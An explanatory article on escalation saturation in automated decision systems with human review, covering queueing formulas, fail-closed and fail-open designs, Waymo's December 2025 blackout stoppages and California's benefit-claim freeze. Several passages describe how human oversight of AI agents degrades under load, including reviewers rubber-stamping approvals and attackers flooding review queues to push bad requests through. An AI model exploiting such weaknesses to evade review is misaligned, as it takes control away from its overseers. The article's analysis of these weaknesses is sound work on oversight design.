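# Escalation saturation and fail-closed behaviour in automated decision systems with human review

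## How a review queue fills, and the four things that can happen next

Escalation saturation can occur in any automated decision system that passes its doubtful cases to people. A bank's fraud filter, for example, approves most card payments in a fraction of a second and sends the suspicious ones to an analyst. Sending a case to a human reviewer is called *escalation*, and the number of cases that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time is their *review capacity*. *Saturation* begins when the rate of escalation reaches or exceeds this capacity. The *backlog* of escalated cases awaiting a decision then grows, and the system has to do something with the cases that nobody has time to read.

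One option is to refuse the request. A system *fails closed* if the requested action does not happen while review is unavailable. For example, a payment stays on hold, a car stops, or a command does not run. It *fails open* if the action goes ahead without review. The terms come from engineering, where a valve that loses power fails closed if it shuts and fails open if it opens. Failing closed is often the cautious choice for a single dangerous request. Under overload, however, the same rule applies to hundreds or thousands of requests at once, most of them harmless, and the people who made them suffer the consequences.

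### A score, a threshold and a person

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, describe a design that fraud units, content moderators and radiology departments share. A model gives each arriving case a risk score *s* between 0 and 1, representing the chance that the model's own answer is wrong. If *s* is below a threshold *T*, the system acts on the model's answer. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a team of human reviewers. The score takes less than a tenth of a second to compute, while a review takes minutes. The share of all cases escalated is the *escalation rate*, so whoever sets *T* also sets the reviewers' workload, often without meaning to.

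The arrangement is appealing because a person is supposed to see every doubtful case. Even when reviewers have plenty of time, this can fail because escalation depends on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. *The Escalation Trap*, a practitioner's essay from Architecting Autonomy that uses the term "escalation saturation", points out that a model can be confident about a case it should not decide, in which case nothing reaches a reviewer. An unsure model also sends reviewers cases that it could have settled.

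Capacity is the larger problem. Wang and Rachev criticise earlier research on when a model should defer to an expert for assuming that an expert's opinion has a fixed price. That assumption works if a firm can buy as many opinions as it likes, as on a crowdsourcing site. But a fraud unit or a hospital department has a fixed team, so each added case delays every case behind it. The delay caused by one more escalation therefore depends on how many cases are already waiting.

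### Why most escalated cases are harmless

Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments (0.1%) are fraudulent, and a filter catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 2% of the good payments. It flags 90 fraudulent payments and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. The reviewers receive 2,088 cases, and only 4.3% of them are fraud.

Most of the flags are false because good payments outnumber bad ones by 999 to one, not because the filter is faulty. With so many good payments, even a small error rate produces more flags than catching most of the fraud does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on AI systems that write and run software, likewise notes that even a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless agent actions that a check flags) can overwhelm the review queue when most actions are harmless. Halving the filter's false-positive rate to 1% would still leave 999 good payments among 1,089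 flags. For fraud to make up half of the flags, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of good payments.

At six minutes a case, the 2,088 flags take about 209 hours to review, or 2.3 hours for each fraud found. If the system holds every flagged payment until it is reviewed, it holds 22 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. A reviewer who approves every flagged payment without reading the case will be right 95.7% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor test of whether reviewers are reading the cases.

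### Utilisation and the length of the wait

Whether the reviewers keep up depends on *utilisation*, which is the number of escalated cases arriving per hour divided by the number the team can review per hour. A team that can review 70 cases an hour and receives 60 has a utilisation of about 86%. In symbols, utilisation is ρ = λ/(*N*μ), where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, *N* is the number of reviewers and μ is the number of cases one reviewer can complete per hour.

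The count has to include all the work a case creates. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of work that people share with AI, adds the time spent reviewing a machine's draft to the expected rework from errors that reviewers miss. The queue is stable only if the average demand for human attention, including rework, stays below capacity. A firm that counts only first reviews will overestimate its spare capacity and may have none.

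Queues form well below 100% utilisation, because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. By Little's law, the average number of cases waiting equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, or *L* = λ*W*. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, give the example of a student who receives 50 emails a day that need an answer and has an average of 150 waiting in her inbox, so her correspondents wait an average of three days. In a steady state, the law holds for any number of reviewers and any order of review. A review team can move urgent cases to the front, and often should, but this adds no capacity and makes the other cases wait longer.

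Little's law gives the wait to anyone who knows the backlog. Predicting the wait from the staffing takes another formula, Erlang C, which goes back to the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang. In words, the mean wait is the chance that a new case finds every reviewer busy, divided by the team's spare capacity. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, who set the formula out in a 2003 review of research on call centres, begin with the offered load *R* = λ/μ, the average number of reviewers that the arriving work keeps busy. Let *A* be the sum of *R*^*m*/*m*! for *m* from 0 to *N* − 1, and let *B* be *R*^*N*/*N*! divided by (1 − ρ). Then:

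- the chance of having to wait is *C* = *B*/(*A* + *B*);
- the mean wait is *W* = *C*/(*N*μ − λ).

As arrivals approach capacity, the spare capacity *N*μ − λ in the denominator of the last line shrinks towards zero, and the wait rises sharply.

### Seven reviewers and 2,000 decisions an hour

Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions an hour and has seven reviewers who each need six minutes per case. Each reviewer can complete ten cases an hour, so total capacity is 70. If 3% of decisions are escalated, 60 cases arrive each hour and *R* is 6. *A* is then 244.6 and *B* is 388.8, so *C* is 0.61, which means about six in ten cases arrive when every reviewer is busy. Spare capacity is ten cases an hour, so the average wait is 0.61 divided by 10, which is 0.061 hours, or 3.7 minutes.

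If the escalation rate rises to 3.4%, reviewers receive one more doubtful case for every 250 decisions. Spare capacity falls from ten cases an hour to two, and the mean wait rises to about 27 minutes. The same formulas give the rest of the table, with Little's law giving the number of cases waiting.

| Escalation rate | Cases per hour | Utilisation (7 reviewers) | Mean wait (7 reviewers) | Cases waiting (7 reviewers) | Mean wait (8 reviewers) |
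|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50 | 71% | 1.0 min | 0.8 | 0.3 min |
| 3.0% | 60 | 86% | 3.7 min | 3.7 | 1.1 min |
| 3.3% | 66 | 94% | 12.5 min | 14 | 2.2 min |
| 3.4% | 68 | 97% | 27 min | 31 | 2.9 min |
| 3.5% | 70 | 100% | no stable value | grows | 3.8 min |
| 6.0% | 120 | 171% | no stable value | grows by 50 an hour | grows by 40 an hour |

At an escalation rate of 3%, an eighth reviewer seems unnecessary, but at 3.4%, adding one cuts the wait by 90%. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents that act through software tools, applies the Erlang formula to the human operators who rule on the agents' requests. It concludes that it makes no sense to choose an escalation rule without considering the staffing behind it.

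At 6% the team is saturated, and averages no longer describe its queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, models the backlog as a running sum: the next period's backlog is the present backlog plus the work that arrives minus the work the team can do, and never less than zero. With 120 cases arriving each hour and 70 leaving, the backlog grows by 50 an hour and reaches 200 after four hours. If the escalation rate then returns to 3%, the team regains its spare capacity of ten cases an hour. Clearing the 200 cases takes 20 hours, or two and a half days if the team works and receives cases for eight hours a day. Preventing this backlog would take at least thirteen reviewers at 6%, or seven if the number of escalations were halved.

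These figures depend on the assumptions behind Erlang C. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that review times follow an exponential distribution, that no case leaves the queue early and that conditions hold steady long enough for averages to settle. At 97% utilisation settling would take days, so the 27-minute figure describes the long run, and waits on the first afternoon may be much shorter. Gans and colleagues warn that predictions can be highly inaccurate when the assumptions fail. They also show data from a small call centre, covering 3,867 hourly intervals from 1999, in which the average wait rises with utilisation much as it does in the formula.

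Erlang C can underestimate the mean wait in review work, where a few cases take much longer than the rest. For small, busy teams, the mean wait is roughly (1 + *c*²)/2 times the Erlang C estimate, where *c* is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean. Erlang C assumes that *c* is 1. If *c* is 2, the wait is about two and a half times as long.

### What pushes a queue into saturation

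The most obvious cause of a full queue is growth in decision volume. At a steady escalation rate of 3%, the seven reviewers reach their limit when volume rises from 2,000 decisions an hour to 2,333. Software can absorb that increase overnight, but adding reviewers takes longer. Gans and colleagues report that call centres can need two or three months, sometimes much longer, to recruit and train an employee, and that many lose over half their staff in a year.

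Other teams are too small from the start because they have only enough reviewers for the average hour. Little and Graves describe a maternity ward with five births a day and a mean stay of 2.5 days. By Little's law, the ward holds 12.5 mothers on average, but they warn that 13 beds would be a mistake because the ward must cope with its peaks. Reviewers' time also cannot be stored, so an idle half-hour in the morning doesn't help in the afternoon.

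Gans and colleagues describe a rule for deciding how much slack to staff, which the Copenhagen Telephone Company was already using in 1913. The number of staff, *N*, is the offered load *R* plus a margin proportional to its square root: *N* = *R* + β√*R*. If an hour of waiting costs ten times as much as an hour of staff time, the best value of β is about 1.68. A centre with a load of 400 then needs 34 extra people and runs at 92% utilisation. For the load of 6 in the example, the rule gives ten reviewers, who would be busy 60% of the time. Small expert teams need proportionally far more slack than big call centres, but a manager who has to justify the idle 40% in a budget meeting will be tempted to cut it.

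Sometimes the model becomes less reliable while the volume of cases stays the same. Wang and Rachev use the term "reliability drift" for periods in which a model makes more errors at the same score because the cases no longer resemble its training data. Being cautious then means escalating more cases, so demand for reviewers jumps just when their judgement is most useful. They say retraining takes hours to weeks, and the firm has to keep operating in the meantime. The step from 3% to 3.4% in the example would be a mild case of drift.

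*Correlated escalations* arrive together because one event made many cases doubtful at once, as the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 did for Waymo's driverless taxis. Erlang C assumes independent arrivals, so it doesn't predict these surges, and a team at 60% utilisation can fall behind within minutes. Recovery time depends on the number of surplus cases. The seven reviewers need 20 hours of normal operation to clear 200 extra cases, whether the cases arrive over four hours or in one burst.

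The last cause is that a submission generated in seconds can take a reviewer six minutes to assess. In the example, ten extra doubtful submissions an hour use up all the spare capacity. The sender may be a nuisance or an attacker. An attacker who knows that an overloaded system fails open can flood the queue to get a bad request through. If the system fails closed, the same flood blocks everyone else's requests.

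*Flow-by-Flow* proposes to cap what enters review and to attach a cost to each submission beyond an identified sender's allowance. This is a form of *load shedding*, deliberately keeping some cases out of the review queue so that the rest get proper attention. The cap protects reviewers completely, since their workload can never exceed it. It helps senders less because, as *Flow-by-Flow* notes, a second queue forms at the identity check if too many of them need one to use the paid route.

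### The four responses

An organisation sets a safety standard, meaning a level of risk above which the model must not decide alone. This standard implies a minimum flow of cases to the reviewers. Wang and Rachev prove that if that flow exceeds review capacity on average, every escalation rule either lets the queue grow without limit or breaks the standard. The solutions they name are hiring more reviewers or rejecting work at the source.

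When the review queue fills, cases can wait, the system can decide alone, or it can refuse. Reviewers can also hurry. The model cannot represent this fourth response because it assumes that human review is perfect at any workload, which Wang and Rachev list among its limitations. In practice, hurrying may be the easiest response, since nobody has to decide on it.

**Cases wait.** If nobody intervenes, the queue lengthens. While an action is on hold, the applicant goes without the money, the account or the journey. If the action has already gone ahead, the review may come too late. *SARC* defines a reversibility window as the time within which somebody can still undo an action without mounting cost. It treats an escalation as ineffective once the expected wait exceeds that window, even if the queue is stable.

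*SARC*'s test is too lenient because it compares the window with the average wait, and some cases wait much longer than average. With seven reviewers, an escalation rate of 3% and a window of ten minutes, the mean wait is 3.7 minutes, which passes the test easily. But according to the Erlang formulas, about 12% of cases wait longer than ten minutes before a reviewer opens them. If the escalation rate is 3.4%, that share rises to 66%.

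**Reviewers hurry.** Seven people can get through 140 cases an hour if they spend three minutes on each instead of six. Even with 120 arriving, the backlog then shrinks by 20 an hour, and the throughput figures improve. But the organisation may now have only *nominal review*, in which a review is recorded but was too hurried to change the outcome. *The Escalation Trap* describes company approval queues that grew so long that reviewers approved whole batches without reading them, while logs, signatures and timestamps kept accumulating. The essay's evidence is a remark by one unnamed practitioner, so it shows how this can happen but not how common it is.

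*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, similarly describes how fatigue and trust in the machine reduce scrutiny until reviewers approve cases automatically. Its remedy is to record each approval against a named person. This makes careless approvals traceable but, as the paper acknowledges, does not address the quality of the person's judgement. A better remedy is to test for the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch, and tracking how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the machine. It also recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more people.

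**The system decides alone.** This can happen when the queue gets too long and somebody quietly raises the threshold *T*. Fewer cases then qualify as doubtful, and the system settles cases that used to need a person. Architecting Autonomy objects that the boundary moved because the queue was long, and nobody asked whether the system should have that authority. If the threshold is designed to move with the backlog, people can at least ask that question in advance.

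A time limit can also expire before the review is finished. Licensed gun dealers in the United States must check buyers through the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System. If there is no final answer after three business days, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale anyway (Giffords, *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records*, 2020). Giffords, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts 261,312 checks in 2019 that the system could not resolve in time. In some of these cases, the dealer completed the sale and the FBI later found that the buyer should have been denied. The FBI then asks ATF, the federal firearms bureau, to retrieve the gun. *Fast Facts* (2021), from the firearm industry's trade association, NSSF, gives 2,898 such referrals for 2019.

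NSSF presents that number as 0.01% of all checks, but the default applies only to unresolved checks, and the number is about one in ninety of those. Even that fraction is not a precise error rate, because some dealers wait longer than the law requires and some investigations never reach an answer.

**The system refuses.** *SARC* requires this whenever no operator can rule on an escalation within the reversibility window. In its worked example of a company's purchasing agent, an order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the software denies it if none has answered by then. *SARC* argues that letting the order through would switch off the escalation rule under load, which is when the rule matters. Refusal also shortens the queue by removing the case. *SARC* does not consider whether the buyer who needed the goods is better off than one whose order sat in a queue for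 half an hour.

### Fail-closed, fail-open and the hold without a limit

"Fail closed" and "fail open" describe what happens to the requested action when review is unavailable, so they do not match the four responses one to one. An outright refusal fails closed. A sale that goes ahead on the fourth day fails open. A system that decides alone, based on its own score, may do either, depending on the case. Nominal review is recorded as neither because a reviewer signed, but reflexive approval allows the action, much as failing open would, and reflexive rejection blocks it.

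The labels also depend on which action is meant. If a platform's software needs a moderator's approval to delete a post, failing closed leaves the post up, whereas if a user needs approval to publish a post, failing closed keeps it down. Anyone who calls a system fail-closed should therefore specify which action it blocks.

A *hold* suspends an action until someone decides. The system fails closed during that time, because the requested action does not happen. People miss this more often with holds than with other responses, because a hold feels neutral when nobody has said no. If the hold has a time limit, the designer has to state what happens when it expires: the gun sale may proceed after three business days, while the purchase order is cancelled after ten minutes.

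Without a limit, the outcome depends on the length and order of the queue. In the example of the saturated team, reviewers clear 70 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 50. Someone whose case arrives after ten hours has 500 cases ahead of it and waits about seven hours. After a hundred hours, the wait is about three days, even if the team works around the clock. If reviewers also take urgent cases first, they may never reach a low-priority case. That applicant is left in the same position as someone who was refused, but has no decision to appeal.

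Even a queue that keeps moving can leave some cases undecided. According to NSSF, which cites FBI data for 2019, 0.7% of delayed firearm background checks were still unresolved after an investigation of nearly three months. If the law had blocked every sale until the check was resolved, those buyers would have been unable to complete their purchases even though no one had decided to refuse them.

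## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs cars that drive themselves and occasionally send a question to a remote worker. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left hundreds of these cars facing dark traffic lights on the same evening. So many cars sent questions that the answers came late, and some cars stood in the road waiting for a reply.

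### From the substation fire to the suspension of service

The power cut began on Saturday, 20 December, with a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation. According to Fortune, it affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, and traffic lights across the area went dark.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers must. In some cases, the software also asks a remote worker to confirm that the car can go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services, that a car waits at the intersection until someone answers, "which usually happens promptly." This review of the crossing fails closed because the car does not cross without an answer.

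Waymo detected the first dark signals about noon, and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. About 3 p.m., it began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. About 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Cars waiting at dark intersections added to the congestion, and the city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home. Waymo suspended its service about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

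City officials say the trouble started sooner. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that trouble with the robotaxis began "almost immediately". She may have been counting from the evening gridlock rather than from noon, when the first traffic signal went dark. An hourly count of the requests would show when the trouble began, but Waymo has not published one.

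### What the published numbers count

Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" to the commission for the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. A stoppage event is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. This is the most widely reported number from the blackout, and several reports misread it as a count of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) also wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, with an average of 1.9 stops each, so some must have stopped more than once.

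The 1,593 stops are also not a count of cars stranded at dark signals. Waymo says that some had other causes, such as congestion or another driver's erratic behaviour, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received. The company has an interest in a low number, but these caveats are plausible for a day of gridlock. The count also excludes waits shorter than two minutes, so the stops kept cars standing for at least 53 hours in total. The actual figure could be much higher, but Waymo has not said how long the stops lasted.

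Waymo said in its first public account of the evening, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that Saturday. The figure appears to count crossings, since many cars could pass the same light. It shows that the cars could usually handle a dark intersection, but not how long they waited first. A car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes and then drove through it safely could count as a success.

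Reports also differ slightly on how many cars people had to retrieve. Waymo told the commission in a filing that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 manual retrievals. SFCTA reports at least 63. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and that first responders moved a car in two cases. If those two cases are additional, the total is 64, one more than the filing allows. No source explains the discrepancy, but it matters little because the retrievals also include cars parked out of the way of traffic, so even an exact total would not show how many cars had to be cleared from the road.

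### Who answers the cars

Waymo calls the people who answer these requests remote assistance agents. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the agents respond to specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty, although some vehicles will be parked or charging at any moment. KQED reported that the company "employs" 70 remote operators, which would be a much smaller workforce, since keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each. The agent and fleet figures date from two months after the blackout. Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were working that evening,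 and a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail put the fleet at the time at more than 2,500.

The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that among Waymo's remote agents, only the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. The figure of 70 includes this team, so fewer than 70 people could help a stalled car that needed more than advice. Waymo has not said how large the team is.

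About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and members of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors asked whether the city should depend on overseas agents in an emergency. Distance probably did not cause the delays. Waymo gives a typical one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second can matter when a car is moving, but it does not explain a two-minute stop. Agents outside San Francisco also had the advantage of being unaffected by the blackout.

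### One cause and hundreds of requests

The blackout produced correlated escalations, whereas on an ordinary day cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a closed lane or a badly parked lorry. If each of 800 cars independently has a 1% chance of needing an agent at any given moment, eight need one on average, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in 10,000. A team of 20 would therefore almost always be large enough.

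That calculation assumes that the cars' problems are independent. A blackout breaks that assumption because the cars are all approaching dark signals. If it raises every car's chance of needing help to 10%, about 80 cars need help at once, and the team of 20 is far too small.

Growth can make a fleet more vulnerable to such an event, in which every car meets the same obstacle, because a larger team of agents normally needs proportionally less spare capacity. Under the square-root staffing rule that call centres use, with β at 1.68, a team with enough work to keep eight agents busy on average should have 13, and could absorb a rise in demand of about 60%. A team with ten times the work needs only about 95 agents, because independent fluctuations partly cancel out in a large group, and could absorb a rise of less than 20%.

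This explanation can only be partial, because Waymo has not said how it sets its staffing, but it is consistent with the company's account. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. With a small fleet and a few dark signals, the checks would have produced only a few extra requests for confirmation, but in December they applied to hundreds of cars across a third of the city.

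A robotaxi waiting at one intersection does not reach the next one, so it sends no new questions about other dark signals. The backlog of such questions was limited only because the cars had stopped moving, whereas suspicious payments keep arriving at a bank however long its review queue is. Stopped cars could also cause further stops. Waymo's count includes cars that were yielding behind another stationary vehicle, and some of those stationary vehicles may have been other robotaxis.

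### Why stopping was not a safe state

An automated vehicle that cannot or should not finish its trip should reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted, but a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on anyone.

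The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. He is concerned about cars that pause in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not. If Waymo's cars keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while they wait for help, he considers them level 4. If they simply pause in the lane, he thinks level 3 arguably fits better. At level 3 a person is part of the safety design, so whether anyone is free to respond to the car affects safety.

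Several companies said that a car that cannot communicate with its remote operator in good time typically pulls off to the side of the road, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies. In December, the connection seems to have worked for most cars, since most eventually drove on by themselves, but answers came late because the agents were busy. Waymo mentioned no time limit after which a waiting car would pull over. If there was none, the car was waiting in the intersection with no limit on how long it could stay there.

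Stopping keeps a car from driving into crossing traffic that it has misjudged, and a single car waiting briefly in a quiet street causes little disruption. The disruption grows with the number of stopped cars, because each one also takes up space that other vehicles could have used to get around the rest. A resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Video played at the March hearing showed fire engines and city buses stuck behind Waymo cars (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

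SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire itself. In January, Waymo's lawyer had described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as "of short duration" and said the company was still reviewing its logs, according to the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). The 40-minute figure is somewhat uncertain, because SFCTA does not explain how the delay was measured and confuses stops with vehicles elsewhere in the same summary. Even a much shorter delay could harm a patient who had no connection with the taxi service.

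Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its hotline for first responders as well as the answers to its cars. Emergency crews used the hotline to ask for stopped cars to be moved. The city's emergency staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through to the company quickly by contacting its executives himself, but an ambulance crew cannot do that.

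### Too few people, a badly run queue or too much caution

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem to Fortune as an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said the blackout did not appear to expose a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Smart Cities Dive reported that he also considered the failure "entirely foreseeable".

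The timeline gives Koopman's criticism some support. By Waymo's account, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo said it did not act sooner partly because PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, said the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. But Waymo could have refused new bookings while letting existing passengers finish their journeys. This form of load shedding would have meant fewer cars approaching dark signals and fewer questions for the agents.

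Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to the depot in waves. Suspending service would not have cleared the streets at once, because returning cars would still have had to cross dark intersections and might have needed help at each one. A parked car needs no more help with crossings and does not block traffic, provided that it can reach a suitable space, which is harder once traffic has stopped around it.

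Soon after the event, Smith also suggested that a badly run queue could create much worse delays than a shortage of staff. He has seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting, queueing and assigning requests. Such delays could occur when robotaxis block one another, as some did in the blackout. If the car at the front of a jam needs an answer before any other can move, answering the car behind it first wastes an agent's time. Handling requests strictly in order of arrival, or treating each car as a separate problem, therefore works badly.

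Smith made clear that he was speculating, and he also considered that communications had failed or that the cars had rejected the agents' advice. Waymo's later account points to a backlog, but it does not show whether the main cause was too few agents or poor use of them. The public figures are not enough to tell, as a rough calculation shows. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, and each had taken an agent two minutes, the work would have totalled 233 hours, enough to keep 21 agents busy from noon until 11 p.m. Seventy agents with no other work could have handled that. But if normal work kept 80% of them busy, only 14 would have been free, and even a steady flow of these requests would have saturated the team. Waymo has not published how long a confirmation takes or how busy its agents usually are.

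Waymo's explanation puts more weight on the blackout itself and on the company's cautious rule for requesting confirmation. The company describes the blackout as a novel challenge for its fleet and says that its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. If so, many of the confirmations probably added little to safety, and the simplest remedy is to request fewer of them. This explanation differs from Koopman's diagnosis more in emphasis than in substance, because Waymo wrote the rule that generated the requests, set the staffing levels for answering them and decided when to suspend the service.

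More staff might help, but only up to a point. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance doubted at the January conference that any company could have enough operators for emergencies, which arrive without warning. His group has a commercial interest in the argument, but his doubt is reasonable, because a reserve large enough for the worst evening would sit idle on nearly all the others.

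By contrast, Tesla's representative said at the same conference that the company's cars in San Francisco, which have driver-assistance software and a person behind the wheel, completed their rides without interruption. Having a driver in each car means there is no shared queue to overload, but it also adds the labour cost that a driverless service is meant to avoid.

### What Waymo changed and what it would not disclose

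Waymo has since reduced the number of requests for confirmation its cars send in a blackout. By the end of January 2026, it had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as without power. Cars in a marked region receive this information and can cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance."

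Waymo has in effect raised the threshold for escalation during a defined event, a blackout, and has done so openly. The thousands of crossings in December suggest that the software can usually manage a dark intersection alone. They do not show how safe it is without confirmation, because the agents may have stopped some bad crossings, and Waymo has not published separate results for crossings with and without confirmation. The change also applies only to dark signals. A flood or an earthquake would raise different questions, and the alert would have to cover those events too.

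Agents can also make mistakes, so their confirmation does not guarantee a safe decision. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The investigators did not link this case to an overloaded queue, but it is a reason to doubt that telling agents to answer faster in December would have been harmless.

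Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a form of triage for operational problems. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Cooper admitted that the company "did not perform well" in communicating with the city, and said it now kept a line open for large events. He also said that Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. He would not commit the company to connecting its software to the city notices that tell vehicles to avoid an emergency scene.

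Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages. At the January conference, its lawyer claimed the number was a trade secret because anyone who combined it with a map of the dark traffic signals could work out how intensively the company uses its fleet. The judge asked whether the raw number alone was confidential, and the lawyer said yes. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed it voluntarily but reserved the right to keep similar data secret in future. At the March hearing, the company still declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

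All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote workers help their cars. Without that figure, an outsider who knows the size of the team and the fleet still cannot calculate utilisation, and so cannot tell how close the system is to saturation on a normal day.

### Regulators and the stoppages of 2026

The city could question Waymo but had little power over it, because state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission looked into the blackout. In its January filing, Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. It also opposed a response-time standard for the staff who help its passengers, arguing that staffing and response times will vary as fleets grow and cars learn to handle more situations alone. A separate California law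 sets a 30-second limit for answering first responders, which was due to apply by July 2026.

Koopman and Cummings proposed tying permits to fleet size, so that a company would have to prove it could handle a large failure before its fleet grew past a certain point. This would address the problem of a confirmation rule designed for a small fleet staying in place as the fleet grew. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported at the end of March that he was asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate.

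Later stoppages had different causes. On 1 March, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. Only one badly placed car was involved, and there is no evidence that the remote assistance queue was overloaded. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that, over the July 4 holiday, Waymo cars idling in gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Electric cars use power while they wait, so a car that at first needs only an instruction to move may need a tow truck after a long stop.

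Heavy rain tested Waymo's planning again on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection near Golden Gate Park, and the water disabled another across town. Waymo acted much earlier than it had in December 2025, but this time it had a weather forecast, whereas the substation fire came without warning. Running fewer cars limits how many can get stuck, but someone still has to retrieve a car disabled by floodwater, however quickly a remote agent responds.

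## Benefit payments and tax refunds held until identity is checked

When a government agency holds a payment until the recipient proves who they are, the wait can last for weeks or months. Hardly anyone sees this queue except the people in it, whereas anyone on the street could see Waymo's cars waiting. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, froze 1.1 million claims after a single fraud screening at the end of 2020. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, holds millions of refunds every spring. Both systems fail closed, because no money goes out until someone completes the check.

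### How California came to freeze 1.1 million claims

The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), estimates that fraud probably affected less than 1% of claims in California's regular unemployment programme before the pandemic. During the pandemic, the federal government paid for temporary extra benefits that lacked the regular programme's basic safeguards, and thieves claimed them with stolen identities. According to state officials, 94% of the suspected fraud was in these federal benefits.

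California's Employment Development Department (EDD) was slow to react to unemployment benefit fraud in 2020. The California State Auditor's report *Employment Development Department* found that EDD paid about $10.4 billion between March and December 2020 on claims it later judged possibly fraudulent. About $810 million went to 45,000 people in prison or jail, because EDD did not check every claim against incarceration records. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021) that a federal inspector general had warned EDD in May 2020. EDD still took about four months to automate a key anti-fraud measure, and it removed another safeguard without fully understanding what it did.

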